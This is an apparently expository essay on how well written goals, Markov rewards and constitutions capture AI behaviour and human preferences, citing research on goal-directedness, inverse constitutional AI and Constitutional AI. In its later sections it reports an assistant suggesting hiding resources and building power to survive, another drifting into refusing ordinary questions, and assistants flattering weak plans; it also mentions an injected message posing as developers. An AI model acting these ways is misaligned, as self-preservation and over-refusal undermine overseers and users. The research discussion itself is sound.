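Some of the missing bits are exchange rates between values. A household robot that has to tidy up quickly without damaging anything can't move a sofa without some risk to the paint. A trained robot accepts a certain risk of a scuff for each minute saved, but "be quick and careful" doesn't specify how much. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work on how hard it is to quantify the harm of scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. Fixed rates would take few bits to describe. Twenty goods need nineteen rates, or 133 bits at seven bits each. But the rates may depend on the case, as the weights of Ross's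 duties do, and then the description could be very long.

A goal can also name two values without specifying when each applies. In shard theory, context determines which values are active. For example, an assistant might be blunt about a colleague's proof and gentle with people who are grieving. If a colleague whose father has just died sends it a proof with an error, the trained policy produces one reply, but the goal "be honest and kind" is consistent with several.

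A goal stated in evaluative words doesn't specify exactly which cases those words cover. Suppose a teenager tells the assistant in confidence that she has stopped eating lunch. The assistant learned from many rated conversations how to distinguish ordinary dieting from dangerous behavior, but the rule "keep confidences unless somebody is in danger" doesn't define "danger". A new system that draws the line slightly differently will reveal secrets the assistant would have kept, even though it follows the same rule exactly.

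Most objectives specify an end and omit limits on the means. Abel and colleagues used a standard test environment, a four-by-three grid in which an agent has to reach a flag and avoid a fire. On 35 per cent of moves, the agent slips at right angles to the direction it chose. They wanted it to be extremely cautious next to the fire, choosing a safe sideways move and waiting for a slip to carry it onward. With the usual reward of 1 for the flag and −1 for the fire, learners reached policies that were close to this on average but not the same. With a reward computed from the two policies that Abel and colleagues considered acceptable, learners quickly reached one of them. But computing that reward required a full specification of both policies, including their caution.

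Finally, a trained policy does something in every situation, including those nobody foresaw. While booking a flight, the assistant might receive a message that claims to come from its developers and orders it to delete its records. No rater saw such a conversation, but the assistant may still stop and check with somebody because it learned to do so in somewhat similar conversations. The goal "Help users with their travel" doesn't specify what to do here. Abel and colleagues describe a formal version of this case, an environment with a state that the agent never reaches. The agent's behavior there can't affect the reward it collects, so no reward function distinguishes an agent that would act well there from one that would act badly.

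### Conduct that no reward can express

Engineers often turn a goal into a reward, and that step can lose information too. A reward is *Markov* if it depends only on the current situation and the agent's action, not on what happened earlier. Abel and colleagues consider a designer who defines a task for a learning agent as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of courses of events. They prove that each of these forms includes tasks that no Markov reward captures.

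A simple example is the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid. The four acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down. For a reward to make all four best wherever the agent starts, it must make every direction equally good in every square, so an agent that zigzags earns just as much.

Simple addition is enough to check a version with two situations. The agent passes through $L$ and then $R$, can take action 1 or action 2 in each, and is supposed to take each action once. The rewards of the two acceptable policies and the two unacceptable ones have the same total:

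$$[r_L(1) + r_R(2)] + [r_L(2) + r_R(1)] = [r_L(1) + r_R(1)] + [r_L(2) + r_R(2)]$$

So Alice can't choose rewards that make both acceptable policies earn more than the unacceptable ones. Anyone who rewards each word separately has the same problem with an assistant that may use British or American spelling but shouldn't mix them.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows exactly when a set of policies can be the full set of best policies for some Markov reward. There must be a list of permitted actions for each situation, and the set must consist of all the policies that keep to those lists. No Markov reward can therefore make random play the only best policy in rock, paper, scissors, because if all three moves are permitted, always playing rock is permitted too.

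Abel and colleagues mostly tested environments with four situations and three actions. Such an environment has $3^4 = 81$ deterministic policies, which can form about $2.4 \times 10^{24}$ sets. Each situation has seven possible non-empty lists of actions, so only $7^4 = 2401$ of these sets meet the condition. This ratio exaggerates the problem, since most of the other sets are arbitrary collections of policies that nobody would want as a task. But when Abel and colleagues sampled 200 random sets, they found some that no reward could express in nearly every setting they tried. They found more when the policies in a set were less alike.

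There are ways round these limits. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that the limits apply to rewards that are Markov with respect to the same description of the situation. If that description also includes the agent's last move, a reward for repeating it expresses "always move in the same direction". Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that using several reward numbers instead of one can characterise every set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate ones. The English sentence also expresses the task. The theorem therefore limits the translation of goals into moment-by-moment scores, but doesn't show how long a written goal has to be.

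Abel and colleagues also show that a task can have a suitable Markov reward in each of several environments without having one that works in all of them. This result matters more for a goal meant for use in new environments, because a designer who knows exactly what they want, but not where the agent will act, may be unable to express that goal as a single Markov reward.

### A goal for every policy

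Any policy maximises a utility function that rewards whatever the policy does, and the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has used this fact to question a common argument about advanced AI. An agent that prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each swap, can lose all its money by trading in circles. According to the argument, a capable agent would avoid such losses, so it would act as if it maximised some utility function. Shah replies that we learn almost nothing from this, because even a robot that only twitches maximises a utility function. A goal stated this way leaves nothing out, but only because it repeats the whole policy.

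Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, restates Shah's point using the example of a twitching creature but disputes his conclusion, arguing that agents still come under pressure to become goal-directed. One reason is that training often scores agents on results, and agents that go round in circles get poor results. But this pressure affects how policies change over time, and doesn't give us a short goal for the policy an agent has now.

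Some policies that look complicated have short goals. "Win at chess", together with the rules and a way of breaking ties, determines every move of a perfect player, because a program could search all possible continuations. No real computer could finish the search, but Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so the loss is close to zero. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that a reward usually describes a task much more succinctly than a policy does, especially when the task involves planning. The loss is large when an agent doesn't perfectly maximise any short goal, which is probably true of the assistant and surely true of people.

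### How well a goal predicts a policy

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), a measure of how much of a policy a goal accounts for. The measure follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when this helps us predict what it does.

To compute it, they take a utility function $U$ and consider every level of success that an agent could have at maximising it. For each level they find the most random policy that achieves it, so that the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal and the agent's skill. They then pick whichever of these policies best predicts the real policy $\pi$, and subtract the score that blind guessing would get. For a single decision with $n$ options,

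$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_m \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log m(a|s) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

where $m$ ranges over the most random policies, $s$ is the situation and $a$ is what the agent does in it.

In one example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and runs towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction gives each run towards the cheese a probability of 0.8. Its average log-probability is $0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 = -0.50$, compared with −0.69 for guessing either direction with equal probability, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always ran towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum.

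These scores use natural logarithms. In bits, the first mouse scores 0.28 out of 1, and the remaining 0.72 is $H(0.2)$, the information about each run that the goal leaves out. A high MEG therefore means that the goal leaves out little information. In the policy with 1,024 situations, the 90 per cent rule accounts for about 544 of the 1,024 bits in a bare list of answers, leaving about 480.

MacDermott and colleagues also tested agents on a larger grid with a cliff along one edge. They widened the target from one square to four and computed the best policy for each width. As the target grew, the score for the reward that the agents were maximising fell, because many policies do well at an easy task, so success is weaker evidence that an agent is aiming at it. But the score stayed high when they searched for the utility function that best predicted the behaviour. The agents headed for the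 nearest target squares, so a goal that valued only those squares predicted their behaviour better. Somebody who wrote down the best-fitting goal would therefore leave out the fact that the other squares were worth reaching too.

MEG can exclude Shah's trivial goals by letting utility depend only on results, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, and not on the agent's own actions. This restriction is awkward for language models because their actions consist of text, and if utility may depend on that text, every deterministic policy can get the maximum score. MEG also covers only the situations an agent actually encounters, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if an early difference leads them into different situations.

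An observer could learn more by designing new situations for the agent. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), such experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only if the observer sees everything relevant and the agent maximises its utility perfectly in both new and familiar environments. Agents built from language models are unlikely to meet these conditions.

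### Which dispositions to keep

An agent that pursues its goals imperfectly has some dispositions nobody would want to keep. For example, an assistant might praise weak business plans when the people who wrote them seem attached to them. It may have learned that people's hopes matter, or its raters may have been biased toward praise. A goal that included "protect people's hopes" would tend to keep the flattery, and one that mentioned only honesty would tend to remove it. Whoever writes the goal has to decide whether the flattery reflects a value or is a mistake.

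Armstrong and Mindermann argue that behaviour can't settle such questions, even with Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all the person's biases. The pair fits the person's policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. They assume the observer already knows $\pi$ completely, so watching the person for longer wouldn't help.

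Without a preference for simplicity, every reward function fits the person's behaviour, because a planner could ignore the reward and produce $\pi$ regardless. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues about *regret*, the shortfall from the best achievable result. They conclude that whatever policy the observer follows on the person's behalf, its regret is at least half of the worst possible under some reward function that fits the behaviour.

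A preference for short descriptions doesn't help much. Running $p$ on $R$ produces $\pi$, so no pair can be much shorter than the policy itself:

$$K(p, R) \geq K(\pi) - c$$

Armstrong and Mindermann give three absurd pairs that come within a constant of this minimum. In one, the person wants nothing and just follows $\pi$. In another, the person wants only to perform the exact actions in $\pi$, and does so perfectly. In the last, the person wants to avoid all those actions and always does the opposite of what they want. Reversing the signs in the sensible pair also produces a pair of nearly the same length, which describes someone who hates everything they seem to love and always chooses what they hate most. MEG doesn't distinguish these cases either, since a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69.

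The result holds for ordinary programming languages, though not for one contrived to give the sensible pair a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to contain judgements about which behaviour is mistaken. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible pair has to specify how much of each price was due to this bias, and why the bias seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also judge mistakes differently. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and the order of questions can change what people report about their own values. This is good evidence that the policy alone doesn't determine the split, but it doesn't prove that the sensible pair is long.

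Separating values from errors requires adding what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*. A common one is that people choose better options more often than worse ones and that their mistakes are random. This rules out the possibility that someone always chooses what they hate most, but it treats every systematic mistake as a preference, so the assistant's flattery would count as something people value. We could instead study the mistakes people make in tasks where we already know what they want, and assume they make similar mistakes elsewhere. We could also trust people's own considered judgements about which of their actions were mistakes.

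Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people call one another irrational all the time and often agree about it, so they must already share many assumptions about what counts as an error. A language model has probably learned a lot about these assumptions from human writing, so it may need little extra information to tell values from errors. But engineers who use its judgements are still making an assumption, because the assistant's behaviour alone doesn't show that those judgements are right.

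Random slips are easier to remove than biases. If each rater errs independently in 10 per cent of cases, the majority verdict of nine raters is wrong in fewer than one case in a thousand, so a policy trained on majority verdicts in 1,024 situations would contain about one such error instead of 102. This calculation assumes that a minority verdict is a slip, but it may reflect a real difference in values. If most raters enjoy praise, their majority verdict will preserve the assistant's flattery, however many of them vote.

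## Compressing human judgements into written principles

Engineers could also look for a goal in the ratings that trained the assistant, without asking the assistant to state one. They would need a short list of principles that explains why raters preferred some answers to others. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, treat this as a compression problem. A *constitution* is a written list of principles for judging or training a model. Usually people write the list, and a model uses it to produce feedback. Findeis and colleagues start from the feedback and search for the constitution $c$ that solves

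$$\max_c\; \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\, p_M(c)\big)\quad\text{with at most } n \text{ principles in } c$$

where $p_o$ are people's original choices and $p_M(c)$ are the choices that a language model $M$ makes when it follows $c$.

### From choices to principles

Each item in the data contains a request, two answers, and a record of which answer somebody preferred. A language model looks at one item at a time and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". Many proposals are nearly the same, so software groups them by meaning and keeps one at random from each group. For every item, the model then records whether each remaining principle favours the first answer, the second or neither.

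Comparing these votes with the real choices shows how often each principle is right. Findeis and colleagues discard principles that are wrong more often than right, along with those that apply to fewer than a tenth of the items. They rank the rest by right votes minus wrong ones and keep the top few. To test the finished constitution, they give it to a language model, ask it to choose between answers, and count how many of the original choices it reproduces. When they skipped testing and filtering the principles, performance fell on every dataset they tried.

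The method worked on invented preferences, such as cats over dogs and lemon ice cream over raspberry, with only 30 pairs of answers to learn from. Findeis and colleagues then tested it on AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs, each judged by four people. GPT-4o did about as well with a constitution as when simply told to pick the better answer, because it had already learned what people usually prefer.

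They therefore reversed every choice and tried again. With a constitution drawn from 65 reversed choices, GPT-4o matched 66 per cent of 65 unseen ones, compared with 27 per cent without it, so the principles clearly affected its verdicts. But simply reversing the verdicts GPT-4o gave without a constitution would have matched 73 per cent. If GPT-4o is available, "pick the worse answer" describes these preferences more briefly than the list of principles does, and probably more accurately. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model, did no better than chance with the same constitutions.

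Findeis and colleagues call a constitution a lossy compression of people's choices and point out that more than one constitution can fit the same choices. The principles needn't be the reasons people chose as they did.

### Why a list is not yet a decision rule

Suppose an assistant's constitution has three principles: be thorough, be gentle and be brief. A bereaved person asks whether a funeral director's invoice adds up. The more thorough answer goes through every error in the invoice, while a gentler and briefer one gives the correct total in a single kind sentence. The second answer wins on a simple count of principles, but the first wins if thoroughness takes priority. The list doesn't specify which method to use.

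In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) use *executor* to mean the model or rule that turns a constitution into a verdict on a particular case. With 30 principles, each of which can favour either answer or not apply, there are $3^{30}$ combinations of votes, or about $2 \times 10^{14}$. An arbitrary rule for combining them would need a table with a verdict for each combination. Simple rules are far shorter. A ranking of the 30 principles can be written in about 108 bits, and "go with the majority" takes one short sentence.

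The length of a written rule depends on the language used to express it. A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads to a different branch. Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree needs at least $2^{(d-1)/2}$ endpoints to reproduce a majority vote among $d$ principles when $d$ is odd. For 29 principles, that is at least 16,384 endpoints.

To measure how much the executor matters, Clifford and colleagues ran the method with six language models on each of three datasets, which gave 18 combinations. Besides AlpacaEval, they used Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare answers to their own questions, and PRISM, which contains ratings from people in many countries who often talked to the models about values or controversial topics. For each combination, the researchers built a constitution of 30 principles by repeatedly adding the principle that most improved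 a majority vote on the training choices.

They also tried refining the principles by dropping weak candidates early, then showing a model the cases where a mediocre principle fails and asking it for a rewrite. The rewritten principles tend to contain exceptions. For example, one favours concrete details "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format". The table gives average percentages for choices not used to build the constitutions.

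| Executor | Choices matched, original principles | Choices matched, refined principles | Agreement with model judge, original | Agreement with model judge, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge | 64.5 | 65.5 | – | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7 | 64.6 | 73.4 | 78.4 |
| Most accurate principle that applies | 60.1 | 62.5 | 71.0 | 75.2 |
| Many decision trees combined | 61.3 | 64.6 | 72.8 | 76.5 |
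| Single decision tree | 58.0 | 62.3 | 67.3 | 74.8 |

Given the same original principles, the model judge and the majority vote disagreed on more than a quarter of the pairs. The judge matched more human choices, but Clifford and colleagues warn that some of its accuracy comes from its own preferences, which it can use wherever a principle is vague. Making the principles clearer nearly eliminated the judge's advantage, which supports this explanation. Even with the refined principles, about a fifth of the verdicts depended on whether the judge or the vote applied them.

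Models also disagree about what a single principle implies. When two different models both thought that one of the original principles applied, they favoured the same answer 72.2 per cent of the time, compared with 73.0 per cent for refined principles. When the same model applied the original principles twice, it agreed with itself 80.5 per cent of the time. So much of the disagreement between models comes from each model's own inconsistency, and differences in how they understand the words account for perhaps eight percentage points. GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3.1 agreed on 79.9 per cent of votes, while every pair that included GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest of the six models, agreed on less than 70 per cent. All six are small or older models, so the strongest current ones might agree more often.

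Applying a written principle as people intend it may require perceiving answers as people do. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used data from PRISM, whose 1,396 participants said how much seven qualities mattered to them before they rated any answers. Participants who gave a quality high priority favoured answers from models that other people perceived as strong on it, but not answers that scored higher on an automatic text measure designed to match it. Features not covered by the survey, such as length, formatting and the language of refusals, were at least as closely related to ratings as those measures. Engineers who built a constitution by asking raters for their principles would probably miss such features.

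Different principles can also fit the same choices about equally well. On PRISM, constitutions generated by DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o-mini matched 65.7 and 66.0 per cent of unseen choices, respectively, with a model as the judge. The first ten principles in DeepSeek's list include expressing understanding of the user's concern and attending to relationships, while the first ten in GPT-4o-mini's include giving cash-flow advice and suggesting regular maintenance.

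### The information in each choice

If each answer in a pair is equally likely to be the preferred one, and the executor is equally likely to err in either direction, its verdict recovers $1 - H(e)$ of the choice's one bit, where $e$ is its error rate and $H$ is the binary entropy. At 65.5 per cent accuracy,

$$1 - H(0.345) \approx 0.07$$

so 93 per cent of the information in each choice is missing. The averages for the three datasets run from 60.6 per cent accuracy on Chatbot Arena to 68.0 on AlpacaEval, or from about 0.03 to 0.10 bits. The same formula applies to the two executors. With the original principles, knowing the majority verdict supplies only about 0.16 bits of the model judge's verdict, and with the refined ones about 0.25.

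The constitutions are also long for the number of bits they save. In an example that Clifford and colleagues print, the refined principles average about 100 characters each, excluding their shared opening words. At one bit per character, thirty of them take about 3,000 bits. At a saving of 0.07 bits per choice, it would take about 43,000 choices to recover those bits, but the training sets contained between 520 and 800. As a two-part code, such a constitution is therefore longer than the list of choices it summarises. It may still be worth having, since people can read it, edit it and apply it to new cases.

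### How much of a choice is noise

Some of the missing 93 per cent may reflect raters' slips and whims rather than their values. *VISTA* (2026) includes a test with simulated diners, whose tastes consist of two numbers, one for spicy food and one for vegetarian food. The diners choose between suggestions with some randomness, so even someone who knew both numbers exactly would predict only 66 per cent of their choices. An accuracy of 65.5 per cent is therefore possible even when values are simple enough for a constitution to capture almost all of them.

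Agreement between people can separate noise from values, at least roughly. Suppose every pair has a settled verdict, and each person independently reports it with probability $q$. Two people then agree with probability

$$a = q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

If people agree 70 per cent of the time, $q$ is about 0.816. Someone who knew the settled verdicts perfectly would predict 81.6 per cent of choices and have 0.31 bits of information about each choice. An executor that matches 65.5 per cent of the noisy choices must match about 74.5 per cent of the settled verdicts, which gives it 0.18 bits about each verdict. If people agree only 60 per cent of the time, the same executor matches 85 per cent of the settled verdicts and has 0.38 bits about each. The corrected figure therefore depends heavily on how often people agree.

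Like the calculation for majority verdicts, this one counts real differences in values as mistakes. Chen and colleagues found that PRISM's participants differed consistently in how much weight they gave to several features, especially length. Information about the individual participant improved predictions of unseen choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of all participants together improved them by 1.11. But half of the participants had six conversations or fewer, too few to estimate their personal weights well, so the small gain is weak evidence that the remaining disagreement is noise.

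Another comparison is with a *reward model*, a network that learns directly from choices to predict which answer people will prefer, and which doesn't have to be short or readable. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) trained one on the Community Alignment dataset, and it correctly predicted 68.6 per cent of unseen choices. A larger model reached 68.7 per cent. Either accuracy amounts to about 0.10 bits per choice, so 0.07 bits compares much better with a reward model's result than with a full bit.

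The comparison is only rough, because Community Alignment isn't one of Clifford and colleagues' datasets and Movva and colleagues removed requests with objectively correct answers. They also report AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random winning case than to a random losing one. Guessing scores 0.5. Their reward models scored 0.769 on Community Alignment, 0.722 on PRISM and 0.716 on Chatbot Arena, so choices were, if anything, harder to predict on the last two. It seems likely that the written principles, together with a judge with a lot of prior knowledge about people, recover most of what a reward model of this size can. But a better model might find patterns that this one missed, so the reward model's score is not an upper limit on how predictable the choices are.

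### A few features and most of the signal

Movva and colleagues also measured how many features a good prediction needs. They represented the meaning of each answer as 1,536 numbers and subtracted one answer's numbers from the other's. A *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that finds recurring patterns, then expressed the difference using 32 features, about four of which were active in a typical pair. A language model described each feature in a phrase such as "uses emojis", and a regression gave each feature a weight.

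On average, these features achieved 67 per cent of the reward models' improvement over guessing, with 93 per cent on Chatbot Arena and 77 per cent on PRISM. Using 128 features instead of 32 did not improve prediction. This is good evidence that most of what reward models learn from such datasets is fairly simple. Much of it is also about style. On Chatbot Arena, headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 percentage points, and refusing the request lowered it by 31.

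The descriptions are less complete than these percentages suggest, because the regression used the features, not the phrases. When another model applied the phrases to new pairs, its judgements had an average correlation of only 0.33 with the features. Storing the features exactly takes 32 lists of 1,536 numbers, or about 98 kilobytes at 16 bits per number, while 32 short phrases would fit in two or three kilobytes.

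The features did worst on HH-RLHF, a dataset of choices about whether answers are helpful and harmless, where they achieved only 30 per cent of the reward model's improvement. Using all 1,536 numbers raised the AUC from 0.587 to about 0.65, still far below the reward model's 0.789, so most of the shortfall existed before the 32 features were selected. One reason may be that the numbers describe the answers without the request, and refusing to help can be right for one request and wrong for another. When Movva and colleagues added information about how answers relate to requests, the AUC rose to 0.674.

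In another of their examples, from Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. Three-quarters of the raters described their politics as centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to the environment is an unlikely explanation. In the sample prompts, people asked for things like an outfit for a formal event, and the losing answer lectured them about renting clothes. The principle "Avoid mentioning sustainability" would fit these choices but give bad results in other contexts, such as when somebody asks how to heat a house cleanly.

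### What a simple moral model missed

The Moral Machine, an online experiment, collected judgements closer to what most people mean by values than choices about formatting are. People made roughly forty million decisions about whom a self-driving car should kill when it could not spare everyone. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) studied the 15.2 million in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians.

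Their starting model adds up the value of each group:

$$v = \sum_i u_i n_i + \sum_m \lambda_m f_m$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of pedestrians of type $i$, such as girls, doctors or dogs, and $u_i$ is the value of one of them. Each $f_m$ is 1 if a moral principle counts for or against the group and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda_m$ is the principle's weight. The model started with two such principles, which penalised saving a group if that required swerving or if the group was crossing illegally. The larger the difference between the two groups' values, the more likely the model predicts people are to save the higher-valued group. With 22 weights in all, it correctly predicted 75.6 per cent of unseen decisions, compared with 76.8 per cent for a neural network with over three thousand parameters.

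To find what the simple model was missing, one could look at the dilemmas where it disagreed most with people. But if $y$ is the data, $g$ the simple model's prediction and $f$ the true tendency, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y-g)^2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[(f-g)^2\right] + \sigma^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise. In a large dataset, the biggest errors may be mostly noise. In the biggest one here, 99.4 per cent of 649 people apparently chose to kill four humans and spare a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11.3 and 25.5 per cent did so. Agrawal and colleagues therefore compared the simple model with the neural network, which had learned to ignore such oddities.

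The network's predictions differed most from the simple model's when a human was crossing illegally, an animal was crossing legally, and saving the human meant swerving. In the simple model, the penalties for crossing illegally and for swerving together outweighed the human's extra value, so it predicted that people would save the animal, but most saved the human. Agrawal and colleagues added a principle that favours humans over animals whatever the circumstances. This made the model worse at dilemmas between criminals and animals, so they added an exception. In a separate experiment, people choosing between a criminal and a dog saved the criminal 11 to 28 per cent less often than they saved other humans.

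Other corrections depended on combinations of facts. People were fairly lenient towards children who crossed illegally on their own, but less so if an adult was with them. After four rounds of additions, the model matched the network's 76.8 per cent and was still readable. A table of the majority choice for each dilemma scores 80.4 per cent, but that is too high to be a fair target because the table is scored on the same decisions used to build it.

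Raising accuracy from 75.6 to 76.8 per cent increases the information recovered from about 0.20 to 0.22 bits per decision, under the same assumptions as before. Over 15.2 million decisions, this small gain saves roughly 300,000 bits, enough to encode a long list of extra clauses.

People could find and name these clauses partly because 42 numbers completely describe every dilemma in the dataset. An exception about criminals applies to thousands of dilemmas, and a network can learn it from millions of decisions. The assistant's conversations about things told in confidence have no fixed list of features, so an exception there may depend on something nobody thought to record.

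## Training models on short and long statements of values

The constitutions that Findeis and colleagues extracted only had to predict choices people had already made. Engineers can also train a model on a constitution, and the model must then act in situations the constitution's writers never considered. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried this with a constitution of roughly one sentence.

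### One sentence as a constitution

Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, asked whether "do what's best for humanity" could replace a list of rules. They used Constitutional AI, in which a language model replaces human raters and judges answers against a constitution of written principles. One model wrote 97,706 questions meant to draw out worrying statements, such as a wish for power or survival. Another wrote two answers to each question, and a pretrained model with 175 billion parameters judged which was better. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these judgments and used its scores as the reward for training an assistant.

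The training used more than the sentence. For each pair of answers, the judge saw one of nine questions, picked at random, such as "Which response from the AI assistant is less existentially risky for the human race?" The nine questions total about 1,000 characters. The judge also saw a few solved examples of the task.

Kundu and colleagues trained another reward model with 20 specific principles, four for each of five traits: desire for power, self-preservation, self-replication, risk-taking and insistence on having its own identity. They tested both reward models on nine sets of about 1,000 multiple-choice questions. The general principle did nearly as well as the specific ones on some traits and slightly worse overall. It did badly on identity, where the reward model trained with it scored the safer answer higher only about 60 per cent of the time. Kundu and colleagues suggest that the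 connection between an AI's sense of identity and the good of humanity is less obvious than for the other traits. A specific principle about identity doesn't require the judge to find that connection.

The general principle also helped the reward model judge ordinary harms, such as toxic language or illegal advice, even though its training questions were about the traits of AI systems. The test used 500 pairs of answers for which four people had independently agreed on the less harmful answer. The model picked that answer more often than a reward model trained on human choices about helpfulness and harmlessness.

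The general principle's effectiveness depended heavily on model size. Kundu and colleagues trained reward models with between 6.4 billion and 175 billion parameters on the same verdicts, and the principle was effective against the worrying traits only at 175 billion. The smaller models were already fairly good at recognising ordinary harm. The exact threshold is specific to the models of 2023, but the experiment shows that a short principle can be useful for training one model and nearly useless for another, even when both learn from a capable judge's verdicts on almost 100,000 cases.

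### What the sentence left out

Kundu and colleagues then trained three assistants, all starting from a model already partly trained to be helpful. One learned only from the general principle. A combined version learned from that principle and from 97,706 human choices about which answer was more helpful. A standard version learned from the same human choices and an ordinary constitution about harm.

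People who talked to the assistants rated the combined one nearly as helpful and harmless as the standard one, and it expressed much less interest in power and survival. When a user asked how it would keep others from taking something it needed to survive, the standard assistant suggested hiding the thing and building up its own power. The combined assistant answered that it would not deceive or harm anyone to survive. The assistant trained only on the general principle declined to advise and recommended asking a human expert. After about 250 steps of training, it had begun to avoid questions in general, and people found it less and less helpful.

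The principle alone didn't rule out an assistant that refuses to discuss anything difficult, because such an assistant may seem harmless to humanity, but the human choices did rule it out. At one bit per character, the nine questions contain about 1,000 bits, while 97,706 choices can contain up to 97,706 bits. The assistant that performed well therefore drew on up to a hundred times as much information about what people wanted as the questions alone contained, not counting its earlier training in helpfulness.

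Some gaps are harder to see. When asked whether it would say that "we should welcome immigrants", the combined assistant replied that AI systems should not express opinions on such issues. None of the nine questions mentions politics. Reasonable people disagree about whether an AI system should be neutral, but the judge and the training that followed made this assistant neutral without any human deciding that it should be. Kundu and colleagues call this a potentially huge problem because the interpretation will depend on culture, language and era. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that the resulting bias towards views common in the training data may be hard to detect before people use the system.

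Later researchers have kept "Do what is best for humanity" as a baseline. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) and *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) both include it as a complete constitution for robots, separate from the nine questions, and *SciFi-Benchmark* describes it as very effective. Anthropic itself moved to longer statements of values.

### What developers write now

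In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, reported that the company was moving away from training the model on a simple list of principles. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, gives the document's length as over 35,000 tokens, the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model processes. *Constitutional adapters* (2026), which used the constitution to generate training data, counts 39 sections. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude’s constitution*, list several Claude models among the contributors.

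A token of English averages a little over four characters, so the constitution has about 150,000 characters. At one bit per character, that is about 19 kilobytes. The judge that Kundu and colleagues used had 175 billion parameters, which at 16 bits each take up 350 gigabytes, nearly 19 million times as much. Most of what such a model stores has nothing to do with values, and its file could probably be much smaller. But even if only a thousandth of the file concerned what people want and how they talk about it, that part would still be thousands of times larger than the constitution.

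The 50,000 rated choices in the earlier example of an assistant contain at most 50,000 bits about what its raters preferred. The constitution, at 150,000 bits, could therefore convey more about its authors' wishes than the ratings do about the raters' preferences, although many of its bits only determine its wording.

According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, the company used that length to explain its intentions and the reasons behind them rather than to add more rules, because it thinks this makes training more likely to cultivate good values. A reason can be an efficient use of bits if the reader understands it. Suppose the assistant's rule about confidences continued "because people who fear exposure stop asking for help". This adds only about 50 characters but bears on thousands of cases. In the case of the teenager who has stopped eating lunch, it suggests that the assistant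 should first encourage her to tell somebody herself. The reason wouldn't help a reader that couldn't predict how a frightened teenager behaves.

OpenAI introduced its own document, the Model Spec, in May 2024 and has revised it since. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) describes an update that emphasised customisation, transparency and the freedom to discuss ideas, with guardrails against real harm. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says one reason for the document is that it wants a clear public framework that people can understand and help to shape.

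The Model Spec combines general principles, such as "assume best intentions", with specific rules and examples. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) discusses an example in which a tobacco company asks for a business plan, and the model is supposed to write it without raising moral concerns. With only a principle against moralising, a reader would have to guess whether it applies to tobacco. The example settles that case, and a reader can use it to judge similar ones.

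### Where long documents run out

Zhang and colleagues looked for cases that a long document doesn't settle. They started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a manager with a board meeting in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to cloud computing will halve IT costs. The researchers also rewrote requests so that the user clearly favoured one of the two values. This gave over 410,000 scenarios, from which they selected a varied set of 300,000.

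Twelve models from four companies answered the scenarios. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. At least two models differed significantly in over 220,000 scenarios, and most of the models disagreed in more than 70,000. These differences alone don't show that any document is faulty, because the companies want different things from their models and the scenarios were designed to be hard.

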